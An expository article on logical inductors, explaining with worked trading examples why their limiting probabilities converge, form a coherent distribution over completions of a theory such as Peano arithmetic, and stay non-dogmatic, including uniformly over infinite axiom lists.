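# What logical inductors believe in the limit: coherence, non-dogmatism and Gaifman inductivity

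## What is a logical inductor, and what does it mean to ask where its beliefs end up?

A logical inductor is a computer procedure that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises those probabilities as a slow search for proofs finds new theorems. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced the definition, which requires only that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited money while risking a limited amount when the probabilities are treated as prices. The procedure runs forever, but its probability for each sentence converges to a fixed number, and much can be proved about these limits without computing them.

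### Being unsure of what already follows

Someone who has not worked out the 87,653rd digit of π will probably give each of the ten possibilities a chance of about one in ten, even though the definition of π fixes the digit and a computer can calculate it. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) opens with the example of the 10^100th digit. The definition fixes this digit too, but nobody has the computing power to find it.

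Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a computer whose program we know. We might be unsure of its output because we did not see the coin toss that chose its input, in which case thinking longer won't help. But if we know the input and just haven't worked out what the program does with it, thinking longer can and should reduce our uncertainty. They call this second kind of uncertainty logical uncertainty.

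Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about statements that can be proved. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "the digit is a 7" is a theorem, and every sentence implies a theorem, so "1+1=2" implies it. Anyone who obeys the law must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. Every other theorem must likewise get probability 1 before anyone has proved it, however long its shortest proof. Philosophers call a reasoner like this logically omniscient. The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950.

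Mathematicians do not reason this way. Garrabrant and colleagues gave the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the zeros of a function that governs how the primes are spread, as an example of a conjecture with a lot of evidence and no proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, working with the AI system Claude, announced a machine-checkable proof of it, 17 million lines long, on 20 November 2026. So the hypothesis already followed from the axioms in 2016, when Garrabrant and colleagues were writing, and a reasoner who obeyed the laws of probability exactly would have been certain of it then. Sensible people were not certain, and a theory of good reasoning should be able to account for their uncertainty.

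### Theories, completions and the sentence Con(PA)

A theory, written Γ, is a set of axioms that a program can list. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, whose axioms describe zero, the successor operation ("add one"), addition and multiplication, and allow proof by induction. From here on, we assume that Γ is consistent, meaning that it does not prove a contradiction.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2013), Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic has independent sentences, which it can neither prove nor refute. A famous example is the sentence stating the system's own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem shows the system cannot prove.

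For PA, this sentence is Con(PA), the statement that no number codes a proof in PA of 0 = 1. Gödel showed how to code any finite string of formulas as a number, so that checking a proof becomes a calculation. Con(PA) then has the form "for every number x, ψ(x)", where ψ(n) is the claim that n does not code a proof in PA of 0 = 1. A program can check ψ(n) for any particular n by decoding n and going through the result line by line. A sentence of this form, whose instances a program can check, is called a universal sentence, or a Π1 sentence.

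Because PA is consistent, every instance ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on is true, and PA proves each one because it can reproduce any finite calculation. The universal sentence Con(PA) is also true. But PA does not prove it, by Gödel's second theorem, and does not refute it either, because PA proves only truths about the ordinary numbers.

A completion of PA is a consistent extension that proves or refutes every sentence of the language. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, give the standard recipe, which starts with the theorems of PA and goes through all sentences in some order. It adds each sentence unless the theory built so far refutes it, in which case it adds the negation. The result depends on the order, since the completion will contain whichever of Con(PA) and its negation is put at the head of the list. Gödel's first theorem applies again to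 the enlarged theory after either choice, so there is always another sentence left to decide, and PA has infinitely many completions.

A consistent theory can contain the negation of Con(PA), even though that negation is false, because PA has nonstandard models. A model of PA is a collection of objects, with operations on them, for which all the axioms hold. In the standard model, the ordinary natural numbers, every object has a name, or numeral, formed by applying the successor operation to 0 the right number of times. A nonstandard model contains a copy of the ordinary numbers and also extra elements, larger than all of these, that no numeral names. In a model where Con(PA) fails, the object that counts as the code of a proof of 0 = 1 is one of these extra elements. PA proves that 0 is not such a code, that 1 is not, and so on for every numeral. These statements don't contradict the claim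 that a code exists, because a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of them.

Exactly one completion of PA consists of all the sentences that hold in the standard model, the ordinary natural numbers. We call an arithmetical sentence true when it belongs to this completion. The axioms of PA are not enough to distinguish this completion from the others.

### Prices, and the traders who bet against them

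A logical inductor learns about its theory from a deductive process, a program that releases a finite set of sentences each day. The set for day n, called D_n, includes all the sentences released earlier. Garrabrant and colleagues' main example is the process whose D_n contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. Taken together, the sentences that a deductive process for a theory releases over all days rule out exactly the assignments of true and false to sentences that are inconsistent with the theory.

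On day n, the reasoner gives each sentence φ a price P_n(φ), a fraction between 0 and 1 that a program can compute. A share in φ is worth one dollar if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. If the price is 0.5, anyone may buy or sell shares in φ for 50 cents that day. We can also read this price as a 50% probability that φ is true.

A trader is a strategy for placing orders at these prices. On a day when φ costs 40 cents and ψ costs 30, a trader that buys three shares of φ and sells two of ψ pays $1.20 and receives 60 cents, for a net spend of 60 cents. If φ turns out true and ψ false, the three shares pay $3 and the trader gains $2.40 overall. If φ turns out false and ψ true, the trader owes $2 on the shares it sold and loses $2.60 overall.

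Traders must be efficient, which means that the time they take to produce the orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, remark that this particular speed limit is not crucial to the definition. Traders' orders must also vary continuously with prices. Without this second restriction, a trader could use self-referential sentences to profit whatever the price. For example, suppose a sentence χ is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader who buys χ below 50 cents and sells it at 50 or above makes money at every possible price. A continuous trader that switches from buying to selling as the price rises must do neither at some price in between.

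A trader's net worth on day n depends on which sentences are true, and this is not fully known. The definition therefore considers every truth assignment that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in D_n true. Many of these assignments will later turn out to be inconsistent with the theory. Each gives a value for the trader's net worth, including cash. A trader exploits the prices if, over all days and all the assignments considered on those days, these values have a lower bound but no upper bound, so its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not.

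In the simplest case, the price of "1+1=2" is 50 cents every day, for ever, and a trader buys one share a day. Let t be the first day on which the deductive process has released "1+1=2". Before day t, some assignments still in play make the sentence false, and under those the trader has lost 50 cents on every share. From day t onwards, every assignment in play makes each share worth a dollar, including the shares bought earlier, so after n days the trader is up by n times 50 cents. If t is 10, the trader's worst valuation is a loss of $4.50, on day 9, and by day 1,000 it is $500 ahead. Its gains keep growing without limit, so it exploits the prices.

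If the price instead stays at 50 cents until the day before the proof arrives and is a full dollar from then on, the same trader makes $4.50 on its early shares and nothing afterwards. This does not count as exploitation, because the gain stops growing. The definition therefore allows doubt about theorems, since it permits any finite run of bad prices and rules out only errors that a trader can keep profiting from.

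A trader can also profit from sentences that no proof will ever settle. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a case with two sentences where the theory proves that at least one is true, but proves neither of them individually. If shares in the two sentences cost 20 and 30 cents, ten shares of each cost five dollars in total and are worth at least ten. Con(PA) and its negation are an example. Exactly one of them holds on every truth assignment in play from the first day, so the portfolio is worth exactly ten dollars, although PA never proves either sentence. A market that kept offering those prices would lose without limit, so the rule also constrains the probabilities of independent sentences.

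A computable sequence of prices satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficient trader exploits the prices. Such a sequence is called a logical inductor. Levine (2026) states the condition in terms of "bounded risk" and "unbounded profit" in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians. The idea descends from the Dutch book arguments of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who defended the laws of probability by showing that someone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. Their standard is too strict for a reasoner with limited time, because a bookmaker who knows one more theorem than the reasoner can already guarantee a profit. The criterion requires protection only against bookmakers who must work efficiently, but this is still a strong requirement. For instance, if no efficient strategy can predict the far digits of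 π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" has to approach 10 cents as n grows, because otherwise a trader could profit by betting on digit after digit.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process by constructing one. The construction first handles a single trader. Each day, a routine called MarketMaker looks for prices at which that trader's orders gain almost nothing. It uses a rule that adds to each sentence's price the number of shares the trader would buy at current prices, then cuts the result off at 0 and 1. Because the orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees a set of prices that this rule leaves unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares that cost a full dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot profit whatever turns out to be true. A brute-force search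 finds fractions close enough to these prices that the gain on day n is at most 2^−n dollars, which keeps the total for all days below one dollar. To handle every trader at once, the construction combines them into a single trader. It lists all the efficient traders, admits the kth on day k, runs a copy of it for each whole-dollar loss limit b, and gives that copy the weight 2^(−k−b). With these weights, the copies together can never lose more than two dollars, so if any trader on the list exploited the prices, the combined trader's gains would be unlimited. MarketMaker keeps those gains below one dollar, so no trader on the list exploits the prices.

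Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Its value lies in showing that a computable procedure can meet the criterion, so theorems about logical inductors are not vacuous.

### Daily beliefs and the limit

The daily beliefs P_n are the procedure's output on day n, and they can be badly wrong. The criterion allows P_10 to give 30% to a theorem with a long proof, or 80% to each of two mutually exclusive sentences. The limiting beliefs, written P∞, give each sentence φ the number that P_1(φ), P_2(φ), P_3(φ) and so on approach. This limit always exists, because if a price kept swinging, a trader could profit forever by buying low and selling high, which the criterion rules out. P∞ is what the reasoner would believe given infinite time, and the procedure does not hold these beliefs on any actual day.

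In the limit, a logical inductor assigns 1 to every theorem and 0 to every sentence the theory refutes. So does a much cruder procedure that prices every sentence at 0, searches for proofs, and raises a sentence's price to 1 when it finds one. But neither Con(PA) nor its negation has a proof, so this procedure leaves both at 0, and a trader can buy one share of each every day for nothing, knowing that each pair is worth a dollar. The interesting questions about the limit therefore mostly concern independent sentences, whose prices no proof will ever correct.

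Three properties of the limit matter most. The limit is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability relative to the theory, and so is a probability distribution over the theory's completions. It is non-dogmatic if it assigns probability 1 only to sentences the theory proves and probability 0 only to sentences the theory refutes. A reasoner is Gaifman inductive if its belief in a true universal sentence approaches certainty as the instances it has seen grow to include all of them. The logician Haim Gaifman proposed this last condition in 1964.

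Logical inductors are coherent and non-dogmatic in the limit, but they are not Gaifman inductive. For example, a logical inductor over PA becomes certain in the limit that each particular number does not code a proof of 0 = 1, yet its limiting probability for Con(PA), the statement that no number does, is below 1. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable procedure can be both coherent in the limit and Gaifman inductive.

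## Why do the probabilities settle, and why on a coherent distribution?

Both proofs work by contradiction. We suppose that some price never settles, or that the settled prices break a law of probability, and then describe an efficient trader that would make unlimited money from the fault while risking a bounded amount. No efficient trader can do that to a logical inductor, so the fault can't exist. Garrabrant and colleagues give both proofs in full, and the traders are simple enough to follow with actual prices.

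### A price that never settles

Suppose the price of a sentence φ falls below 40 cents and rises above 60 cents, both infinitely often. A trader can buy one share whenever φ costs less than 40 cents, sell it when the price rises above 60 cents, and then repeat. Each round trip earns more than 20 cents. A share might turn out to be worthless while the trader holds it, but the trader would lose only what it paid for that share, so it is never more than 40 cents down overall. After a thousand round trips, it is more than $200 ahead.

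All of this trader's profit is cash from changes in the price, so it doesn't depend on whether φ is true or whether anyone will ever prove or refute it. The argument therefore applies to Con(PA) as well as to a sentence about a digit of π.

If a sentence's price fails to converge, there is a gap between the lowest and highest levels it keeps coming back to, and a band with fractions as its edges, like the one from 40 to 60 cents, fits inside that gap. For every sentence and every band, there is a trader with both written into its program. The criterion rules out exploitation by every efficient trader, so nobody needs to know which of these traders would succeed.

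A trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices, but the trader described so far orders a whole share at 39.9 cents and nothing at 40.1. Garrabrant and colleagues replace this jump with a ramp. For our band, the trader starts buying when the price drops below 45 cents and reaches its full order at 40. It starts selling above 55 cents and reaches its full order at 60. At 43 cents, two fifths of the way from 45 down to 40, it orders two fifths of a share.

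The other difficulty is risk. Suppose a trader buys one share every day the price is low and sells one every day it is high. The price might stay low for 10 days and then high for 10, then low for 100 and high for 100, then low for 1,000. The trader profits on each completed batch. But when it holds 1,000 shares bought at 40 cents, it has $400 tied up in shares that may be worthless, and its earlier batches have earned only $22. A batch of 10,000 would put $4,000 at risk, against earnings of $222. Because its possible losses have no limit, this trader does not meet the definition of exploiting the market, even though it has never sold at a loss.

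The repaired trader avoids this by keeping track of what it owns. Let H be the amount of φ it holds at the start of the day, b the strength of its signal to buy (0 at 45 cents or more, 1 at 40 or less) and s the strength of its signal to sell (0 at 55 cents or less, 1 at 60 or more). Its order for the day is

(1 − H)·b − H·s shares.

The trader can buy only enough to bring its holding, H, up to one share, and can sell only what it holds, so H stays between 0 and 1. If it starts with nothing and the price is 43 cents, it buys 0.4 of a share. If the price is still 43 cents the next day, it buys 0.4 of the missing 0.6, which is 0.24. When the price falls to 38 cents, it buys the remaining 0.36.

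We can now check that the repaired trader still makes unlimited money. It never buys above 45 cents and never sells below 55, so on every trade it does at least 5 cents a share better than if the price had been 50. Let V be the total number of shares it has traded, counting purchases and sales alike, and let H now stand for what it holds after the latest trade. If every trade had taken place at exactly 50 cents, its cash would be −0.50·H dollars, the cost of what it still holds. Its actual cash is therefore at least

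0.05·V − 0.50·H dollars.

H is at most 1 and a share's value is never negative, so the trader's net loss can't exceed 50 cents under any truth assignment. Whenever the price goes from below 40 cents to above 60, H falls from 1 to 0, which adds at least one share to V. If this happens infinitely often, the trader's cash grows without limit.

The trader is also efficient. Its rule for day n refers to all the earlier orders, but writing it out takes only n copies of the same few equations. So the price of every sentence converges, although the proof gives no date by which any given price will be close to its limit.

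### Limits that break the laws of probability

Every sentence now has a limiting probability, and the next step is to show that these numbers fit together. Garrabrant and colleagues prove three conditions, for all sentences φ and ψ:

- If Γ proves φ, then P∞(φ) = 1.
- If Γ refutes φ, then P∞(φ) = 0.
- If Γ proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ).

The other familiar laws follow from these. For example, suppose Γ proves that φ implies ψ. Then φ and "not ψ" exclude each other, so their probabilities add up to the probability of "φ or not ψ", which is at most 1. The probability of "not ψ" is 1 − P∞(ψ), so P∞(φ) can't be greater than P∞(ψ). This law makes it impossible to doubt a theorem that hasn't been proved yet, but this isn't a problem in the limit, where there has been time to prove every theorem.

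For an example of the third condition, let φ be the negation of Con(PA), and let ψ be the sentence "PA is consistent, but PA with Con(PA) added as an axiom is inconsistent". PA neither proves nor refutes either sentence. They can't both be true, because φ denies the first half of ψ. Suppose their limiting prices are 0.3 and 0.4, while the limiting price of "φ or ψ" is 0.6.

The disjunction ought to cost 70 cents, so at 60 it is too cheap. A trader buys one share of it for 60 cents, sells one share of φ for 30 and one share of ψ for 40, and has 10 cents left over. If either φ or ψ is true, the trader receives a dollar on the disjunction and owes a dollar on the true sentence. If both are false, it receives and owes nothing. The trader keeps its 10 cents in every case and can make the same trade again the next day.

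The daily prices only approach 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, so the trader has to wait until all three stay within one cent of their limits. In this example, φ and ψ can't both be true under any truth assignment that respects "and", "or" and "not". In other cases, the trader must also wait until the deductive process has released enough theorems to rule out both being true. The starting day is a fixed number in the trader's program, and again nobody needs to know what that number is. From then on, the trader gains at least 7 cents a day under every truth assignment not yet ruled out. If the disjunction were priced too high instead, a trader could sell it and buy φ and ψ.

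Each of the first two conditions can be proved with a trader that trades in only one sentence. If a theorem had a limiting price below 1, a trader could get rich by buying a share every day, like the earlier buyer of "1+1=2". If a refutable sentence had a limiting price above 0, a trader could get rich by selling a share every day. These traders place the same order every day whatever the prices are, so they satisfy the continuity requirement.

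These simple traders are enough because we already know that prices converge. If prices kept moving, the disjunction might be underpriced one day and overpriced the next, and a trader that always bought it could lose as much as it gained.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare their proof to the standard Dutch book arguments, which use the same portfolio. But a logical inductor may accept that portfolio on any finite number of days, so their proof establishes the laws of probability for P∞ but not for P_n.

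### From sentences to whole completions

So far P∞ is a list of numbers, one for each sentence. The coherence theorem shows that these numbers all come from a single probability distribution over the completions of Γ. P∞(φ) is the probability that a completion drawn from this distribution contains φ.

Gaifman (1964) proved this step in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, showing that any probabilities satisfying the three conditions come from a distribution of this kind. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had started the work of assigning probabilities to the sentences of a formal language. According to *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (Gaifman and Snir, 1982), he considered only a fragment of a language, with names and simple predicates but no way to say "for every". Gaifman extended the idea to full first-order languages, including the language of PA.

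The set of completions that contain φ, written [φ], is given the weight P∞(φ). This weight is well defined because if [φ] = [ψ], then Γ proves that φ and ψ are equivalent, so they have the same probability. If φ and ψ exclude each other, then [φ] and [ψ] are disjoint, and by the third condition the weight of their union is the sum of their weights.

But many sets of completions don't correspond to any single sentence. For example, no sentence picks out the set containing only the true completion of PA, because adding one true sentence to PA always leaves others undecided. We can get this set only as the intersection of infinitely many sets [φ], one for each true φ. To give such sets a weight, the distribution has to be countably additive, which means that the weights of any infinite sequence of non-overlapping sets must add up to the weight of their union.

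Finite additivity does not guarantee this. On the positive whole numbers, for example, we could give weight 0 to every finite set and weight 1 to every set that leaves out only finitely many numbers. The weights of any two non-overlapping sets of these kinds add correctly. The set of all numbers from 1 up, the set of all numbers from 2 up, and so on each have weight 1, but no number belongs to all of them. In a countably additive measure, the weights of sets that shrink to nothing in this way must shrink to 0.

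This can't go wrong for completions because proofs are finite. Mercier and colleagues write out the argument for PA. Take sentences φ1, φ2, φ3 and so on, each implying the one before, so that the sets [φ1], [φ2], [φ3] and so on never grow. Suppose that no completion contains all of these sentences. Then adding them all to PA gives an inconsistent theory, because any consistent theory can be extended to a completion. A proof of a contradiction in this theory has finitely many lines, so it uses only finitely many of the sentences, up to φ20, say. Since φ20 implies all the earlier ones, PA refutes φ20, and so the weight of [φ20] and of every later set is exactly 0.

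Logicians call this principle compactness. A set of sentences is consistent if every finite part of it is. Given compactness, Carathéodory's extension theorem extends the weights uniquely to every set that we can form from the sets [φ] by taking complements and countable unions and intersections, so P∞ determines the whole distribution. Mercier and colleagues also prove the converse, that every probability measure on the completions gives coherent probabilities to the sentences.

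### What the distribution ranges over

PA has as many completions as there are infinite sequences of zeros and ones. We can picture the completions as the paths through a tree that forks at each sentence PA and the earlier choices leave open. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, there is always another fork ahead. The limiting probabilities determine how the total weight of 1 divides at each fork.

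Only one of these paths is the true completion. Every other completion contains a sentence that is false of the ordinary numbers, so it holds only in nonstandard models. Some contain the negation of Con(PA), and their combined weight is the limiting probability that PA is inconsistent. Yuan describes a coherent distribution over PA as uncertainty about which model of PA is the "true" natural numbers. This description works as long as we count two models as the same when they make the same sentences true, because P∞ can't distinguish such models.

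Gaifman and Snir chose a narrower range of possibilities. Their models all have the ordinary natural numbers as their domain and interpret addition and multiplication in the same way. They differ only in how they interpret some extra "empirical" symbols, such as a predicate P where P(13) means that the 13th toss of a coin lands heads. Every true sentence of pure arithmetic, including Con(PA), therefore has probability 1, and all the uncertainty is about the empirical symbols. This suits someone who wants to study evidence about the world and take the mathematics for granted, but it excludes the uncertainty about arithmetic that a logical inductor is meant to handle.

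Because of this wider range, certainty about every instance of a universal sentence doesn't imply certainty about the sentence itself, even with countable additivity. For example, PA proves every instance of Con(PA), so the set of completions that contain all the instances has weight 1, but some of those completions also contain the negation of Con(PA).

Coherence doesn't require any uncertainty either. If all the weight were on a single completion, every sentence would have probability 0 or 1, and all three conditions would still hold.

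### Earlier procedures, and the weakness of limit coherence

Computable procedures with coherent limits existed before logical inductors. Demski (2012), in *Logical Prior Probability*, described a way to build a theory at random. A simple grammar generates random sentences one after another, and the process accepts each sentence only if it is consistent with those already accepted. Demski defined the probability of a sentence as the chance that the resulting theory contains it.

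These probabilities are coherent because the process produces a random completion. A provable sentence never contradicts what the process has accepted, so the process accepts it as soon as the grammar generates it, which eventually happens with probability 1. For the same reason, the process eventually accepts either each sentence or its negation. Gaifman's distribution is the distribution of the resulting completions. Demski started with no axioms, but the process can also start with the axioms of PA.

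No program can carry out this process exactly, because that would require always being able to tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski's approximation generates one random theory after another and spends a limited time looking for contradictions in each. When it finds one, it removes the latest sentence and continues. To estimate the probability of A, it extends each theory until either A or its negation appears, and counts how often A comes first. The time limit rises with every new theory, so undetected contradictions become rarer, and the fraction of theories containing A approaches the probability that the exact process would give.

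A coherent limit is a weak requirement, however, because it applies to each sentence separately and sets no deadline for its probability to settle. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a program that takes a number and outputs a number. A reasoner could be 100% sure that the program outputs 0 on input 7, and also 100% sure that it outputs 1, until the reasoner finishes running the program. If the reasoner then corrects both probabilities, the limit is unaffected.

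We can spoil any procedure that is coherent in the limit without changing its limit. On day n, the spoiled version gives probability 0.9 to every sentence with more than log n symbols and keeps the original probabilities for the rest. Each sentence has a fixed length, so the change affects it on only finitely many days. But on every day, all except finitely many sentences have a worthless probability, and a sentence with a long proof may keep one until well after the proof has appeared.

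Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, proposed a stronger condition, which applies to whole sequences of sentences. They call a sequence quickly computable if a program can write out its nth sentence in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The proofs of these sentences may be far longer. A procedure is inductively coherent if it satisfies three requirements:

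- Its probability for a contradiction approaches 0.
- For any three quickly computable sequences where Γ proves, for each n, that exactly one of the three nth sentences is true, the probabilities it gives those three sentences on day n have a sum that approaches 1.
- If each sentence in a quickly computable sequence provably implies the next, its probability for the nth sentence on day n converges.

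To apply the second requirement to theorems, take a quickly computable sequence of them and let the other two sequences repeat a contradiction. The probability of the nth theorem on day n must then approach 1, even if its shortest proof is far too long for anyone to have found by day n. The requirement also implies limit coherence, because a sequence that repeats one sentence forever is quickly computable. If φ and ψ exclude each other, then exactly one of φ, ψ and "neither" is true, so their limiting probabilities add up to 1. The limiting probabilities of "φ or ψ" and "neither" also add up to 1, which gives the addition law that the limiting probability of "φ or ψ" is the sum of those of φ and ψ.

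To show that the condition can be met, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues modified Demski's process to draw random programs instead of random sentences. Each program writes out a possibly infinite list of sentences, and the process accepts or rejects the whole list. A short program can list infinitely many theorems, and after enough draws the process has probably drawn that program. It then accepts all the theorems on the list together, including those with very long proofs.

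Their condition still leaves out some kinds of good judgement. For example, it does not require assigning a probability of about one in ten to "the 10^100th digit of π is a 7", and they wrote that they did not yet know how to combine it with earlier work on such statistical patterns. The logical induction criterion covers both their condition and these patterns.

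## How much doubt remains about sentences that no proof settles?

Coherence alone would allow a reasoner to end up certain of a false sentence, the negation of Con(PA), and no theorem of PA would correct the mistake. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor over PA avoids this, because its limiting probability for every sentence independent of PA lies strictly between 0 and 1. They also prove lower bounds on these probabilities.

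### Cromwell's rule

Statisticians call the advice to avoid complete certainty Cromwell's rule. Dennis Lindley named it after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". In its usual form, given in Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, the rule reserves probability 1 for statements that logic can show to be true and probability 0 for those it can show to be false.

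The reason for the rule is Bayes' theorem, by which we update the odds on a hypothesis by multiplying them by how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Lindley's example was the hypothesis that the moon is made of green cheese, which he would give perhaps one chance in a million. Suppose astronauts bring back samples of cheese, which are ten million times likelier if the hypothesis is true. The odds rise from one in a million to ten to one in favour, a probability of about 91%. Someone who started at 0 would stay there, because ten million times 0 is still 0. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* uses the logarithm of the odds, a scale on which 0 and 1 are infinitely far away, so reaching them from any ordinary starting point would take infinitely strong evidence.

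Lindley's exception for logic covers statements like 2 + 2 = 4, but it also covers statements about digits of π that nobody has computed, so it is too broad for a reasoner with limited time. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider a stricter rule that forbids probabilities of 0 and 1 for any sentence that nobody has proved or refuted. They trace the idea to Carnap.

How much it matters if a reasoner breaks this rule depends on how it revises its beliefs. If it uses only Bayes' theorem, a probability of 0 is permanent. If it can also change its beliefs in other ways, it can give a sentence probability 0 on Monday and 40% on Tuesday, so the natural requirement is the weaker one that its beliefs shouldn't get stuck at 0 or 1 for a sentence with no proof or disproof.

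### Any single day can be wrong

A logical inductor's beliefs on a single day can break the stricter rule as badly as we like. For example, if we set the price of every sentence to 0 on day 23, the inductor gives no chance that day to "1+1=2", to Con(PA) or to the negation of Con(PA), but it is still a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. They call this closure under finite perturbations.

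For the proof, suppose that some efficient trader exploits the prices with the ruined day 23. We want to build a copy of it that exploits the original prices, which would be a contradiction. The copy should place the same orders as the first trader every day, and the only difficulty is that a trader's orders can depend on old prices. For example, a trader might look up the price of φ on day 23 and buy that many shares every day from then on. If the price was 0 in the ruined market and 0.4 in the original, the copy would buy 0.4 of a share a day where the first trader buys nothing. To prevent this, we write the ruined prices into the copy's program, and it uses them wherever the first trader would look up a price from day 23.

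The two traders now always hold the same shares and differ only in the cash they paid on day 23. If the first trader got 1,000 shares for free that day, the copy paid at most $1,000 for them, so its net worth is never more than $1,000 below the first trader's. If the first trader has limited losses and unlimited gains, so does the copy.

This argument needs the damage to stop eventually, because a trader could profit without limit from prices that collapsed again and again for ever.

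Even unaltered, the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct breaks the rule. Each day it lists prices for finitely many sentences and gives every other sentence price 0, so it always gives probability 0 to infinitely many theorems and infinitely many independent sentences. These zeros are harmless because they are temporary. Garrabrant and colleagues also mention that a logical inductor could briefly be 100% sure that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four, which is false, before eventually correcting the mistake.

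### Why the limit stays away from 0 and 1

The limit P∞ is non-dogmatic, which means that P∞(φ) > 0 if Γ does not refute φ, and P∞(φ) < 1 if Γ does not prove φ.

The proof again describes a trader. Suppose Γ does not refute φ, but the price of φ falls towards 0. The trader starts with one dollar. It buys one share when the price drops below 50 cents, a second when the price drops below 25 cents, and so on, halving the threshold each time. Here are its first five purchases:

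| Purchase | Price paid is below | Total spent is below | Shares held | Net worth if φ is true is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50¢ | 50¢ | 1 | $0.50 |
| 2 | 25¢ | 75¢ | 2 | $1.25 |
| 3 | 12.5¢ | 87.5¢ | 3 | $2.125 |
| 4 | 6.25¢ | 93.75¢ | 4 | $3.0625 |
| 5 | 3.125¢ | 96.875¢ | 5 | $4.03125 |

The amounts ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on never add up to more than 1, so the trader never spends more than its dollar. But if the price tends to 0, it eventually drops below every threshold, so the number of shares grows without limit. After k purchases, the trader has lost at most a dollar if φ is false and gained more than k − 1 dollars if φ is true.

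Those gains count as exploitation only if they occur under a truth assignment that the deductive process has not ruled out. Because Γ does not refute φ, some completion of Γ contains φ. The matching truth assignment makes every theorem true, so the deductive process never rules it out. Under this assignment, each of the trader's shares is worth a dollar, and the trader's net worth has no upper bound. The trader therefore exploits the market. No trader can exploit a logical inductor, so the price of φ can't tend to 0.

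If φ is independent, this trader never collects any money, because no proof of φ will arrive. The argument depends on counting gains that exist only under some truth assignments. If we counted only shares in sentences that the deductive process has released, the trader would show a small loss forever, and its trades would not stop the price of an independent sentence from falling to 0.

To keep its orders continuous, the trader uses ramps like those in the proof that prices converge. It starts buying its first share when the price is just below 50 cents and increases the order to full size at 25 cents. It starts buying the second just below 25 cents, and so on, so it still never pays more than the prices in the table.

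Such a trader exists for every sentence, whether or not the theory Γ refutes it. If Γ does refute φ, the trader loses up to a dollar while the price goes to 0, as it should. The upper half of the result follows without another trader. If Γ does not prove φ, then it does not refute "not φ", so P∞(not φ) is above 0. By coherence, P∞(φ) = 1 − P∞(not φ), so P∞(φ) is below 1.

For a logical inductor over PA, Con(PA) and its negation therefore both keep some probability forever. In the tree of completions, both branches at every fork get some weight. This also lets us ask what the reasoner would believe if it learned an independent sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues note that conditioning on a sentence that already has probability 0 causes problems.

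### Theories with infinitely many axioms

Non-dogmatism concerns one sentence at a time. This is enough for a theory with finitely many axioms, because we can join the axioms with "and" into one sentence. But many important theories, including PA and ZFC (the standard axiom system for set theory), have infinitely many axioms. PA, for example, has an induction axiom for every formula with a free variable.

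Garrabrant and colleagues consider the case where Γ is pure logic, with no axioms about any particular subject, and the language contains a symbol "∈" that could mean anything. Suppose a reasoner estimated the probability that "∈" obeys all the axioms of ZFC by treating each axiom as a separate 50:50 coin toss. It would give ten axioms together a probability of 1/1024, and twenty axioms less than one in a million. Every finite collection would have a positive probability, as non-dogmatism requires. But these probabilities shrink to 0 as more axioms are included, so the reasoner would be certain that "∈" violates at least one axiom of ZFC, despite having no proof of this and no idea which one.

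A logical inductor avoids this kind of certainty as well. Let φ1, φ2, φ3 and so on be a list of sentences that some program can produce, and suppose that Γ remains consistent when we add all of them. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is then a single number ε > 0 such that

P∞(φn) ≥ ε for every n.

They call this uniform non-dogmatism and credit Demski with first stating the requirement formally. To apply it to ZFC, let φn be the conjunction of the first n axioms. The probability of φn never rises as n grows, but it stays at or above ε. Since the distribution over completions is countably additive, the completions that contain every axiom of ZFC have total probability at least ε. This assumes that ZFC is consistent. If it weren't, logic alone would refute some finite collection of its axioms, and the probability of that collection would go to 0.

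The trader in the table doesn't help prove this, because it buys shares in only one sentence. In the coin-toss example, each φn has a limiting price above 0, so a trader that traded only φn would buy a few shares and then stop. The proof requires traders that spread their purchases over the whole list.

For each whole number k, we define a trader that buys at most k + 1 shares in total, in any sentences on the list. It buys only at prices below 1/(k + 1) dollars, so it never spends more than one dollar. Each trader looks at one sentence a day, so we first rearrange the list to make every sentence come up infinitely often. With k = 99, for example, the trader buys up to 100 shares at less than a cent each. Suppose that no ε works for the list. Then some sentence on it has a limiting price below half a cent, so the trader eventually buys all 100 shares. Because all the sentences on the list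 can be true together, there is always a truth assignment consistent with what has been proved so far that makes each share worth a dollar. Under that assignment, the trader is at least $99 ahead.

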